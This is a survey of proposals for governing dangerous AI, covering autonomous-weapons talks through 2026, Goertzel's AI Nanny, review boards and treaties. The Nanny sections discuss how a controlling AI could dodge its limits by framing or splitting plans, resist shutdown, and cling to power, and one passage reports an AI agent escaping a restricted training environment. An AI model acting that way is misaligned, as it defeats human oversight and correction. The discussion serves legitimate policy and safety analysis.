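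Focusing on a concrete weapon helped the campaign more with publicity than with enforcement, because new software alone could make a drone autonomous. Gubrud and Altmann proposed a partial remedy in 2013. For each attack, the operator would keep the video and a record of the human command, sealed with a cryptographic code that would reveal any later change. Investigators could then request these records after a suspicious attack. The records would show whether a person had ordered the attack, but not how long that person had considered it.

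### Talks without a treaty, 2014–2026

The campaign has not won a ban. The experts held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. No major military power has adopted the moratorium that Heyns requested.

The main obstacle is that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so any member can block a text. If each of its 128 current members were 99% likely to accept a draft, and they decided independently, there would be only about a 28% chance that all of them accepted it. In practice the objections come from a few states with large weapons programmes, which makes agreement less likely still.

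Supporters of a treaty therefore also turned to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority but are not binding. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. The United States supported it, but in 2025 joined Russia in voting against a later text. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

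The CCW's expert group had until 2026 to draw up the elements of a possible agreement. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the two organisations called for binding rules in August. On 5 September the group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Campaign groups complained that leading countries were stalling.

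The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide what to do with the text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that he asked delegates in a video message for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating one. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

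Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the rest of the conference:

- **Earlier in the week:** A clear majority supports a proposal to "negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states would prefer to finish in one year.
- **Thursday evening:** The draft lists "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
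- **Friday afternoon:** A new draft refers to a "framework protocol", which nobody seems able to explain.
- **Saturday, about 2:00:** The draft now refers to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer settles whether it would be binding.
- **Saturday, 3:30:** "Negotiate" has become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions has gone.

Magnus Løvold favours a treaty and relied partly on what delegates told him in the corridors, so his account of Russian and American motives calls for some caution. News reports agree with him about the result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the talks will continue for two more years with no commitment to binding rules, and that activists blamed Russia and the United States. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from a Japanese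 news site, reports that the experts will recommend whether the document they draft should have legal force. Any state can then block a binding version.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year". The states had agreed in 2013 to talk, and the consensus rule that made the first meeting easy to accept has hindered everything since.

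Autonomous weapons have meanwhile moved closer to ordinary use. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike on their own had appeared in some conflicts but were not yet widespread. The campaign originally aimed to ban autonomous weapons before anyone had investments or military doctrine to defend, as states had done with blinding lasers, but it has largely lost that chance.

Løvold concluded that willing states would have to make a treaty outside the CCW. Landmine campaigners had done this in the 1990s, after the CCW produced only weak restrictions, and opponents of cluster munitions did the same in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The landmine ban still reduced the use and trade of mines far beyond its member states, but in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

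## Ben Goertzel's AI Nanny, 2011–2012

Most earlier proposals relied on officials, companies or professional bodies to restrain dangerous technology. Ben Goertzel, who had taken a middle position in the 2003 debate between Hibbard and Yudkowsky, doubted that such bodies could keep up and wanted to give the job to a machine. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) described an AGI somewhat more intelligent than people that would watch over the world and hold back dangerous inventions for up to 200 years, then hand over to a better AI.

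### Choosing against a singularity

The philosopher David Chalmers had argued in 2010 that AI far beyond the human level would arrive within centuries unless something stopped it. *The Singularity*, his reply to commentators, divides the things that might stop it into two groups. "Situational defeaters" are catastrophes and resource shortages. "Motivational defeaters" are a loss of interest in building more intelligent successors or a decision not to build them.

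Chalmers thought that if no singularity occurred in the next few centuries, a motivational defeater would be the most likely reason. Goertzel's journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) presents the Nanny as one plausible defeater of this kind. People might build it to delay the singularity until they knew how to make it go well, or to prevent it permanently. Permanent prevention goes beyond the 2011 essay, which treated a permanent restriction on technology as undesirable.

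If everyone able to build a superintelligence has to keep deciding not to, a single exception is enough to defeat the decision. The Nanny would make one group's decision binding on everyone. Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to the journal issue, wrote that Goertzel wanted to constrain AI internally and externally. Built-in goals would constrain the Nanny, which would in turn constrain every other AI.

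### The specification

Goertzel called his list a rough sketch of a class of systems, and expected a real Nanny to differ from it.

| Part | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence somewhat above the human level | Outwitting people who build dangerous technology, while staying more predictable than a vastly superhuman machine |
| Links to surveillance systems worldwide, online and in the physical world | Finding dangerous projects early |
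| Control of robots, robot factories, self-driving cars and building systems | Acting on what it finds |
| An explicit set of goals, and a procedure for choosing the actions that best serve them | Letting the designers decide what it pursues |
| A strong inhibition against changing those goals | Keeping its power from serving other ends |
| A strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence | Preventing an intelligence explosion |
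| A duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity | Making the wait comfortable |
| A duty to block technologies that threaten its ability to do its job | Holding back stronger AI and other dangerous inventions |
| A strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance | Keeping it within what the public would accept |
| A duty to stay open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it has misread its goals | Correcting mistakes in the original wording |
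| A duty to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Ending the arrangement |

Goertzel called the machine "mildly superhuman", but suggested that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. Apes don't supervise people, and their survival in the wild now depends largely on human decisions. The advantage that would let the Nanny control human inventors would also make the machine very hard to control.

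### Goertzel's case

The argument in the 2011 essay has five premises:

1. Halting the rapid advance of technology is impracticable.
2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and prevent disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would very probably bring about a good singularity.
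5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

To illustrate the second premise, Goertzel imagined a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training joining terrorists who wanted to bring down civilisation. He was thinking of synthetic biology and nanotechnology as well as AI. The danger can grow as more groups become able to cause a catastrophe, even if nobody becomes more malicious. If ten groups each have a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing one, the yearly risk is 0.01%. With 10,000 such groups, it is almost 10%.

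Goertzel thought proposals to relinquish dangerous technologies would fail for lack of an enforcer. Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment would need policing, and Goertzel considered government agencies too slow and unsophisticated to do it. Joy's broader version would lack an enforcer between countries. If the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, Goertzel expected China and Russia to take advantage instead of doing the same. He thought Friendly AI would solve the problem but needed astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science.

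The third premise is the least secure, partly because of Goertzel's own reply to critics who told him that worldwide surveillance was too hard. He said that the technology was advancing fast and that everyone might soon be able to see what everyone else was doing. If so, human inspectors could see it too, and the gap between them and the people they watch might not keep widening.

### A regulator that someone must first invent

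The Nanny would regulate research as a government does, by monitoring it, forbidding some of it and enforcing the ban. But it could not start until somebody had built a slightly superhuman AGI, which is one of the technologies it was meant to control. Until then, other teams could continue unhindered. A reader who commented under the essay expected several rival AGIs to emerge at about the same time, with no guarantee that the Nanny would be the strongest. The proposal is therefore similar to the build-it-first view, but with a goal that Goertzel thought was easier to achieve.

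Goertzel believed people could build an AI Nanny in a couple of decades with an effort like the Manhattan Project. He thought it would not be too difficult to give it the right goals if the system's goals were written explicitly, as in his own OpenCog. He conceded that this might be harder in a system that closely copied the brain and that its designers understood only weakly. The leading AI systems of 2026 don't copy the brain in detail, but they are closer to the second case because their developers can't read the systems' goals from an explicit list.

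Critics also told Goertzel that installing a Nanny would require a world government. He replied, "OK, yes it would … sort of", explaining that either one party would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would cooperate more closely than they did in 2011. He found both routes conceivable and expected cooperation to become easier once leaders saw the danger.

A party that installed the Nanny alone would be seizing control of the world. A strong majority of people might well oppose this, so installing the Nanny could violate its own rule against actions that such a majority opposes. Other states would also have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. The cooperative route avoids these problems, but governments able to agree on a machine with power over all of them might also be able to agree on a treaty instead.

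Goertzel considered whether the developers might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. He thought they had a good reason not to, because people who suspected such an override might capture and torture them for the password. But honest developers could be suspected too, and the Nanny would protect dishonest ones as soon as they switched it on. His better answer was that an open, international and democratic project would make a hidden override less likely, because more people would be able to look for it.

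### Whether a safe Nanny is easier than Friendly AI

Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon disputed the fourth premise. According to LessWrong's wiki, they thought that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI.

Goertzel's reply was mainly about self-improvement. He thought that keeping goals stable through radical self-improvement raised hard philosophical and technical questions, whereas building a Nanny was "merely" a very difficult engineering project. This is a real advantage, since the Nanny would not go through the thousands of redesigns that worried Yampolskiy and Fox.

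The designers would still have to give the Nanny the right goals. Althaus's *LINK* (2011), a LessWrong post about the essay, drew detailed criticism from the commenter jimrandomh. He thought that a temporary cap on an AI's intelligence was probably a good safeguard during development and testing, but that a capped AI controlling the whole world would have most of the same safety problems as a full Friendly AI.

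For example, the rule about majority opposition might not restrain the Nanny, because it could influence whether people object to a plan by choosing how to present it. It could also divide an objectionable plan into steps that each look harmless. Some plans might be too complicated for anyone to object to, and after some years people might trust the Nanny so much that they objected to nothing.

The Nanny's goals could also drift without any change to its program, because the world would change. A machine that must prevent involuntary death might have to decide, a century later, whether deleting a computer copy of a person counts as such a death. The duty to accept correction is meant for such cases, but jimrandomh called it a security hole. A Nanny that accepts good corrections may also accept bad ones from a persuasive person. He suggested restricting the right to correct it to a trusted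 group of exceptionally good thinkers, who would then have to stay sane and keep their values into extreme old age.

Goertzel admitted that this was "a tough problem, without a perfect solution", and that the Nanny might misread the correction rule. He wanted people to gain experience with the machine before giving it much power. Such experience would catch some mistakes, but good behaviour in a laboratory is weak evidence of how the machine would behave once nobody could stop it.

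Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, thought a Nanny would be even harder to build than Friendly AI, because the usual difficulties would be about as serious and the designers would also have to make the machine carry out one specific wish. I find Muehlhauser and Salamon's weaker claim more convincing, because the ban on self-improvement removes part of the problem. But Goertzel needed the Nanny to be much easier to build, and he did not show that it would be.

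Nesov also objected on political grounds that the idea was so vague that almost any AGI project could describe itself that way without changing what it did or understanding the risks any better. This didn't surprise Wei Dai, who had predicted a few weeks earlier that many future AI projects would at least claim to take Friendliness seriously. All the leading AI companies now make that claim.

### The danger of permanent rule

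Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. Richard Kennaway answered on LessWrong that temporary political measures often become permanent. Britain, for example, reintroduced income tax as a temporary measure in 1842, and Parliament has renewed it every year since.

The handover is also difficult because the AI that is supposed to replace the Nanny would be a threatening technology, and building it would require research and prototypes that the Nanny has a duty to block. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, suggested that Goertzel probably meant to block only unauthorised or unsupervised work. In that case, the Nanny would decide who may design its successor. Goertzel thought that if nobody had solved the hard problems after 200 years, people might launch the Nanny again for a couple of hundred more.

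Goertzel did not expect the Nanny to become a tyrant by choice. He argued that the saying "power corrupts" is about human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to swap them for selfish ones. This is a good answer to the fear that the Nanny would become greedy, but a machine can hold on to power without greed. Critics cited Omohundro, who expected capable AIs to resist being switched off whatever their goals. Goertzel replied that Omohundro's arguments were mainly evolutionary and applied to AIs competing with rough equals. But an AI has reason to avoid being switched off even without competitors, and the Nanny would have explicit orders to stop anything that threatened its work.

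Even a Nanny that obeyed its instructions perfectly would run a world in which nobody could hide from it or remove it. Goertzel agreed that this was odious and compared it to government, which he also found odious but necessary. But people can vote out or overthrow a government, which is an important difference. Goertzel answered only "Oops" when he asked himself what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the Nanny started.

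Goertzel's main defence was that the alternatives might be worse, an argument that depends heavily on his low opinion of human institutions. If the world faces a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, it has about a 13% chance of getting through 200 years. A good Nanny that cut the yearly risk to 0.1% would raise that chance to 82%. If a badly built Nanny also counts as a catastrophe, building one is worth the risk as long as the chance of building it badly is below about 84%. But if ordinary institutions could hold the yearly risk to 0.2%, the world would have a 67% chance without any Nanny, and building one would be worth the risk only if the chance of a bad one was below about 18%.

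### The open-source alternative

Goertzel did not commit himself to the Nanny. He said the idea irritated him, and called the essay a "call to brains" rather than a call to arms. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) took a different approach in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They thought nobody could guarantee a friendly AGI, but that developers could improve the odds. Their methods included teaching an AGI ethics through experience, slowing the early stages of self-improvement and keeping people closely involved in them. They also hoped that a community of AGIs with similar values could correct any member that went wrong, though they admitted this would fail if one member improved itself too fast for the others to respond.

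They preferred to develop AGI in the open, partly because they distrusted "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone. The leaders of such a group might lose control of it, outsiders might seize its work, or a member might defect. All these objections apply to a team that builds a Nanny and installs it without permission.

The two proposals also rest on different views of terrorists. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that malicious people could copy an open design, but observed that terrorist groups made little use of the dangerous knowledge already available, because their recruits could seldom turn it into working technology. If that remained true, the alliance of terrorists and young scientists in the Nanny essay would be much less of a threat, though Goertzel and Pitt did not claim to know how safe this made people.

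Neither author expected governments to ban AGI before or after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that useful human-level AI is coming. Before that moment, a ban would have to separate AGI from ordinary AI, and a recent workshop of a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on definite tests. Goertzel and Pitt could not imagine the US government forcing search engines back to AltaVista's 1997 standard, or stopping a hedge fund's programmer from replacing an approved formula with better machine learning code. After the moment, they thought, the benefits would be too obvious for a ban, and countries would compete faster than diplomats could negotiate. A failed ban might also let a country that cared less about ethics build the first AGI.

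ChatGPT's release was probably the closest thing to their Sputnik moment, and no major power has banned AGI since. But regulators have found a rough way to single out the largest general-purpose models without defining or testing for general intelligence. They use compute thresholds, like the European Union's, which don't cover search engines or trading programs.

Goertzel has remained sceptical of regulation. Faggella subtitled *Ben Goertzel*, a later podcast interview, "Regulating AGI May Do More Harm Than Good". This fits the Nanny essay better than it may seem to, since Goertzel proposed a machine guardian largely because he had little faith in human regulators.

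### A Nanny made of narrow AI

Alexey Turchin, a Russian researcher on existential risk, tried to keep the Nanny's function without its superhuman intelligence. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, described four levels of Nanny:

1. A surveillance network with little intelligence enforces a worldwide ban on self-improving AI.
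2. A large international project builds an AI that relies on stored knowledge and models more than on flexible reasoning.
3. An "AI police", a network of narrow AIs that are each good at a limited task, watches for self-improving AIs and other dangers.
4. A highly intelligent Nanny of Goertzel's kind does the work, with the same control problems as any other strong AI.

People could set up the first and third levels before anyone had built AGI, which is a major advantage over Goertzel's version. These levels also avoid most of the problem of giving a superhuman machine the right goals. But the danger of tyranny would then come from the people running the surveillance rather than from the machine, since a government could use the surveillance against its opponents as easily as against reckless programmers.

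Turchin and colleagues thought a Nanny might require a united world government, which they considered unlikely to form peacefully. A visible disaster might change that, such as a computer virus based on narrow AI wrecking infrastructure in many countries. They also warned that using one country's AI to stop another's could amount to an act of war.

### Limits on superhuman AI in 2026

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of cap. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

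Their reasoning is close to Goertzel's. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as warning that humans might not be able to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Like Goertzel, they would hold AI at a level people might still manage while safety research continues.

The proposed measure for OpenAI's limits is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Goertzel's comparison with apes had no such measure. OpenAI's limits also have no fixed term, whereas the Nanny might make people wait another 180 years after they had solved the problem. The limits would leave several companies in competition, which OpenAI supports in *People must remain in control of the future* partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power, and the Nanny would be an extreme example of that.

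OpenAI's plan has no machine guardian, so human institutions would have to enforce its limits. Constantin notes that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one did not. People could revise or abandon such an agreement if it proved to be a mistake, which they could not do with a Nanny, but a company could also abandon it to get ahead. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment, and that the pause put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. It wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, but a company that refused to join would gain from the others' restraint, just as Goertzel expected China and Russia to gain if the United States stopped alone.

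## Review boards, agencies and treaties for AGI, 2001–2013

Unlike Goertzel, who thought officials were too slow to control dangerous technology, several writers between 2001 and 2013 thought officials could do it with institutions designed for the job. Their proposals went from a general call for agencies to a fairly complete outline of a treaty.

### Ordinary agencies instead of relinquishment

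James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, answered Bill Joy's call for relinquishment in a 2001 paper. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he wanted governments to regulate AGI as they had regulated earlier technologies, by making state agencies responsible for it and cooperating with other countries. He expected that a ban would move the research abroad. He also thought Joy's example of biological weapons was a bad precedent, because no country had given up peaceful biological research, such as work on vaccines.

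Hughes (2007) returned to the subject in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, after Joy's essay had alerted campaign groups. One of them, ETC, wanted a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until scientists had dealt with the safety issues.

In Hughes's approach, officials make the decisions, and the legislature sets their powers and the evidence they need. A drug company, for example, already has to show a regulator its trial results before it can sell a drug. But such agencies usually act just before a product goes on sale, and a dangerous AGI might do its damage in the laboratory. The agency would also need powers over development, as Hibbard's inspectors would have had.

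### Posner's catastrophic risk board

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago who applied economics to law, suggested a law requiring scientists in dangerous fields to submit their projects to a federal board for review. The board would forbid any project that created an undue risk to human survival.

AI had only a small part in Posner's book. *The Big One*, a review by Parson (2007), lists the book's four main risks, which include asteroid impacts and a catastrophic chain reaction in a particle accelerator but not AI. The Harvard Crimson quotes Posner as imagining that "superintelligent robots" might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us", but he thought that dedicated work on the problem could wait while people gathered more information.

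Posner favoured weighing the costs of a risk against the benefits of taking it, and valued human extinction at a deliberately low figure of $600 trillion. On that figure, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction counts as a loss of $600 million, and a one-in-a-billion chance as $600,000. This method works fairly well for asteroids, because astronomers can estimate how often large ones hit the Earth. Nobody in 2004 could say which probability was closer for an AGI project, and the board's decision would depend on the answer.

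### Boards modelled on medical ethics review

In a paper that first appeared online in 2012, Yampolskiy and Fox argued that AGI research was unethical without careful safety design in advance. Their argument did not require a probability estimate. They proposed boards like those that have reviewed university experiments on people since the 1970s. They acknowledged that the existing boards had little formal power to enforce their decisions, but thought they had still regulated what researchers did.

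Yampolskiy and Fox proposed review boards on which AI experts with some training in ethics would read each research proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI or might lead to AGI. Narrow AI, such as a program that sorts mail or checks spelling, could go ahead. Research that might lead to AGI would face restrictions ranging from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban. The boards would encourage safety research unless it was itself too dangerous. Yampolskiy and Fox also wanted the boards because an AGI modelled on humans might be able to suffer, a concern closer to the original purpose of ethics boards.

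Even a good board would have difficulty sorting the proposals. Suppose it reads 10,000 a year, of which ten could lead to AGI. If it recognises nine of those ten and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it flags about 209 projects, 200 of them harmless, and misses one dangerous one. Such a board could reasonably supervise every project it flagged, but it would have trouble justifying a ban on all of them.

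Yampolskiy and Fox did not explain who would appoint the boards or make researchers obey them. Universities take ethics boards seriously partly because the US government requires board approval for the human research it funds. A company that funded its own AGI research would not have that reason to cooperate.

### Wilson's treaty

The most detailed proposal came in 2013 from Grant Wilson, a law graduate at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. His paper, *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, outlined a single treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. Wilson thought only bioengineering was an immediate threat. But he expected the three technologies to merge, and he wanted states to be able to add new technologies to the treaty without negotiating another one.

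Wilson built the treaty on the precautionary principle. The UN climate convention uses a weak version, under which governments should not treat scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone action. Wilson wanted a version that obliged them to act. It would work as follows:

1. A body of experts examines a technology. Its members include scientists, lawyers, government officials and representatives of civil society from around the world.
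2. The experts decide whether there are "reasonable grounds for concern" that the risk is higher than society accepts. Wilson took this test from a European Commission paper.
3. If there are, every member state has to regulate the technology, or even prohibit it until researchers know more.
4. The developers have to rebut the concern before they can continue.

Under Wilson's proposal, the experts could order affordable precautions against the worst case even when no amount of research could establish its probability. The proposal's example for AI was an approved failsafe in any superintelligent system that directly or indirectly controlled weapons.

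The experts could also require permits and reports, ban technologies and punish violations that had caused no harm. Member states could overrule them only by a majority or two-thirds vote, so no single government could block a decision, unlike in the talks on autonomous weapons. Persuading powerful states to join on those terms would be hard.

Wilson did not trust ordinary courts with such questions. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, had asked courts in several countries to stop it, fearing it might destroy the Earth. An American appeals court refused to hear the case because it considered the danger too speculative. Wilson proposed "science courts", whose judges would understand the science and would have to consider minority opinions. For some activities, the developer would have to prove that there was no unacceptable risk.

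Laboratories above a certain level of danger would have to register, give notice of some of their work and open their records to international inspectors. Scientists would belong to professional bodies similar to bar associations and would have to report colleagues who broke the rules.

These measures fit biology better than AI. Wilson suggested putting electronic locators in DNA synthesisers and limiting the number of dangerous laboratories, but he did not identify any equipment that would reveal an AGI project. Hibbard's limit on computing speed would have partly filled this gap.

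Wilson also looked for an organisation to run the treaty. In an article for IEET, a technology think tank Hughes had co-founded, he considered the UN Environment Programme, which already worked on biosafety and nanotechnology. AI seemed to fall outside its mandate, so he thought a new body might be best. His institute, GCRI, promoted the article alongside a crowdfunding campaign for such treaties.

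### A self-improving program in a private laboratory

Suppose that in 2013 a Californian company with forty employees and no government grants announces a program that rewrites its own learning code. Each version finds improvements faster than the last.

An agency of the kind Hughes wanted would ask for test results. It could stop a company's work if it had power over software not yet on sale. If the company then moved to Singapore, the outcome would depend on how well the two countries' regulators cooperated.

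Posner's board could act only if the law listed AI as a dangerous field, which is doubtful given how little AI worried him. If AI were listed, the cost he assigned to human extinction would justify banning a project that promised $50 million in benefits if its chance of causing extinction were above one in 12 million. Neither the company nor the board could show which side of that threshold the project fell on.

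The board proposed by Yampolskiy and Fox would have an easier decision, because they regarded self-improvement as one of the abilities that make AGI dangerous. Enforcing the decision would be harder, because the company received no grants that the board could cut off, and a ban would need a law, which Yampolskiy and Fox had not drafted.

Under Wilson's treaty, the announcement itself might give the experts reasonable grounds for concern. The United States, and Singapore if it was also a member, would then have to restrict or suspend the project. This is the only one of the schemes that specifies a response to the company's move. But the experts would need time to meet and reach a finding, and governments would need time to act on it. In a hard takeoff, the program might be out of anyone's control by then.

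The company made all this easier by announcing its work. If it had kept quiet, Wilson's inspectors might still have found the work, or an employee might have reported it, but the review boards would have had no proposal to review.

### McGinnis's case for funding instead of regulation

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, thought governments should support safe AI and leave other AI alone. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he proposed grants modelled on those of the US National Institutes of Health. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that advanced AI and included appropriate safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. He preferred grants to a prize because nobody could define "friendly AI" clearly enough to judge the winner.

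He took the term "friendly AI" from the Singularity Institute but disagreed with its wish, as he understood it, for government to keep out. He thought public money could help friendly AI beat less friendly versions. He also expected AI to help governments foresee the effects of other new technologies. His panels would have welcomed an application from the Californian company, but the company could have ignored them.

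McGinnis's first objection to bans was that nobody could verify them. A nuclear bomb requires substantial infrastructure, whereas AI research, he wrote, "can be done in a garage". This is wrong for the leading systems of 2026, which developers train in enormous data centres. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already suggested that advanced research usually needs large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. McGinnis's argument is still a good one against controls on ideas and on trained models that anyone can copy.

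This argument also counts against McGinnis's own plan, since grants to careful researchers would not stop a careless team in a garage. He answered that the funded AI might keep a lead in computing power and help people find defences against the others. His plan is the build-it-first view with public funding, and it depends on someone being able to make AI safe in time. McGinnis was optimistic about that because he thought the main danger was an AI indifferent to human welfare, which programmers could fix by making it weigh human values. Yudkowsky had already explained why that was hard, in exchanges with Hibbard during much of 2003.

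His second reason was that hostile states would have more reason to develop AI if the United States gave it up. This is a strong argument against giving up AI unilaterally, but a weaker one against safety rules, whose effect depends on how much they slow a country down. Suppose two countries each have a 50% chance of building AGI first, and whichever wins has a 30% chance of losing control of it. Each then has a 35% chance of being first with an AGI it can control. If one adopts rules that cut its own risk of losing control to 10% but reduce its chance of winning to 40%, its chance of being first with a controllable AGI rises slightly, to 36%, and the overall chance that somebody loses control falls from 30% to 22%. If the rules reduced its chance of winning to 20%, however, its chance of being first with a controllable AGI would fall to 18%.

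The same argument has been popular with governments in recent years. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by removing safety rules that might slow it in the race with China or the United States. Abiri accepts that AI creates national security problems but argues that the right response is stronger regulation.

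McGinnis's third reason was that people would ignore a ban. He focused on Joy's idea of an oath for scientists, arguing that many would refuse to take it because they did not share Joy's fears, and that governments would not let military researchers keep it. Private industry would pay scientists well to break it, and even a sincere scientist could not always tell which discoveries would lead to dangerous AI. These objections are convincing against an oath but weaker against Posner's board or Wilson's treaty, which would rely on legal penalties, although both would also face the difficulty of recognising dangerous work.

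Funding and regulation are also easier to combine than McGinnis suggested. A panel that funds only projects with appropriate safeguards regulates the people who accept its money, much as the NIH did with recombinant DNA.

### The survey of 2013

In July 2013 MIRI published a report by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy that tried to cover every major type of response to the danger from AGI. It had 82 pages and more than 250 references. Sotala, who wrote most of it, called it the first comprehensive survey of the field. A journal version followed.

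The survey divides the responses into three groups. Societal proposals change what people and governments do. External constraints restrict an AGI from outside, for example by confining it to an isolated computer. Internal constraints shape what it wants. The journal version gives these verdicts on the societal proposals:

| Response | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Wait until AGI is closer | Reasonable only for someone confident that AGI is remote or harmless, that early work is useless, or that extinction would not matter |
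| Integrate AGIs with society | Laws that give AGIs a reason to respect human property | Requires safe AGIs and a soft takeoff |
| Regulate research | Review boards, treaties, safety grants and surveillance | General support, but the best method is unclear |
| Enhance people | Copying human minds into computers | Might help to control AGIs until safe ones exist |
| Relinquish AGI | A ban on AGI or on more powerful computers | Not viable |

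The case for integration came mainly from Robin Hanson. He pointed out that societies let retired people keep their wealth although younger people could band together and take it. If AGIs needed property law to deal with one another, they might leave humanity's savings alone too. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered with the example of British horses, whose numbers fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924 because their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. AGIs might also respect property rights while tricking people into ruinous trades. Someone would have to police the AGIs, and humans could not do so for long without the help of safe ones. Their survey therefore concluded that it was better to work on safe AGI directly.

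The authors saw ethical problems with surveillance and strong political resistance to it, and they doubted that the public would accept a vast surveillance network just to prevent dangerous AGI. If governments built such networks for other reasons, regulators might use them. The survey also reports a more attractive idea from Carl Shulman, in which machines would inspect secret facilities and could report only treaty violations.

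Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation mainly because they considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. But they expected serious difficulties, because one country could defeat the effort by refusing to cooperate, lobbyists would influence the rules, and developers who thought the danger exaggerated might obey only the letter of the law.

They rejected relinquishment because no society had ever permanently given up a technology with so many uses. Western countries had abandoned the insecticide DDT and the gases that damage the ozone layer, but these had reasonable substitutes. Anthony Berglas, whom the survey cites, had proposed outlawing more powerful processors and destroying existing ones, but later told the authors he no longer thought it could work.

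Regulation and relinquishment are less distinct than the verdicts imply. Yampolskiy's own boards could ban an AGI project completely, and banning every such project would amount to relinquishment. The survey's objection applies mainly to a permanent ban, and much less to one that lasts until someone knows how to build AGI safely.

### Boards, institutes and treaties in 2026

Governments have set up many bodies to study advanced AI but have given few of them the power to stop it. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States founded its own institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Both test leading models, usually by agreement with the companies, and neither has a regulator's general power to forbid projects. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create a similar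 institute, according to LawAI (2026), an organisation that studies AI law. The decision fulfilled a promise Germany made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

The United States has adopted part of Posner's idea. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of the largest threats. RAND (2024) researched AI, asteroids, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and supervolcanoes for the assessment. The assessment does not involve approving or forbidding research. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argued that procedures are the main reason American regulators seldom apply cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes, and proposed reforming the institutions. The Commerce Department can restrict some AI through export controls, but Congress has not created a board to judge whether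 research endangers human survival.

The European Union comes closest to Hughes's ordinary agency. Its AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and the European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. The EU AI Act also requires companies to report incidents, but it defines an incident in terms of AI systems rather than the models inside them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that officials could defeat the purpose of the reporting duty by reading that definition too literally.

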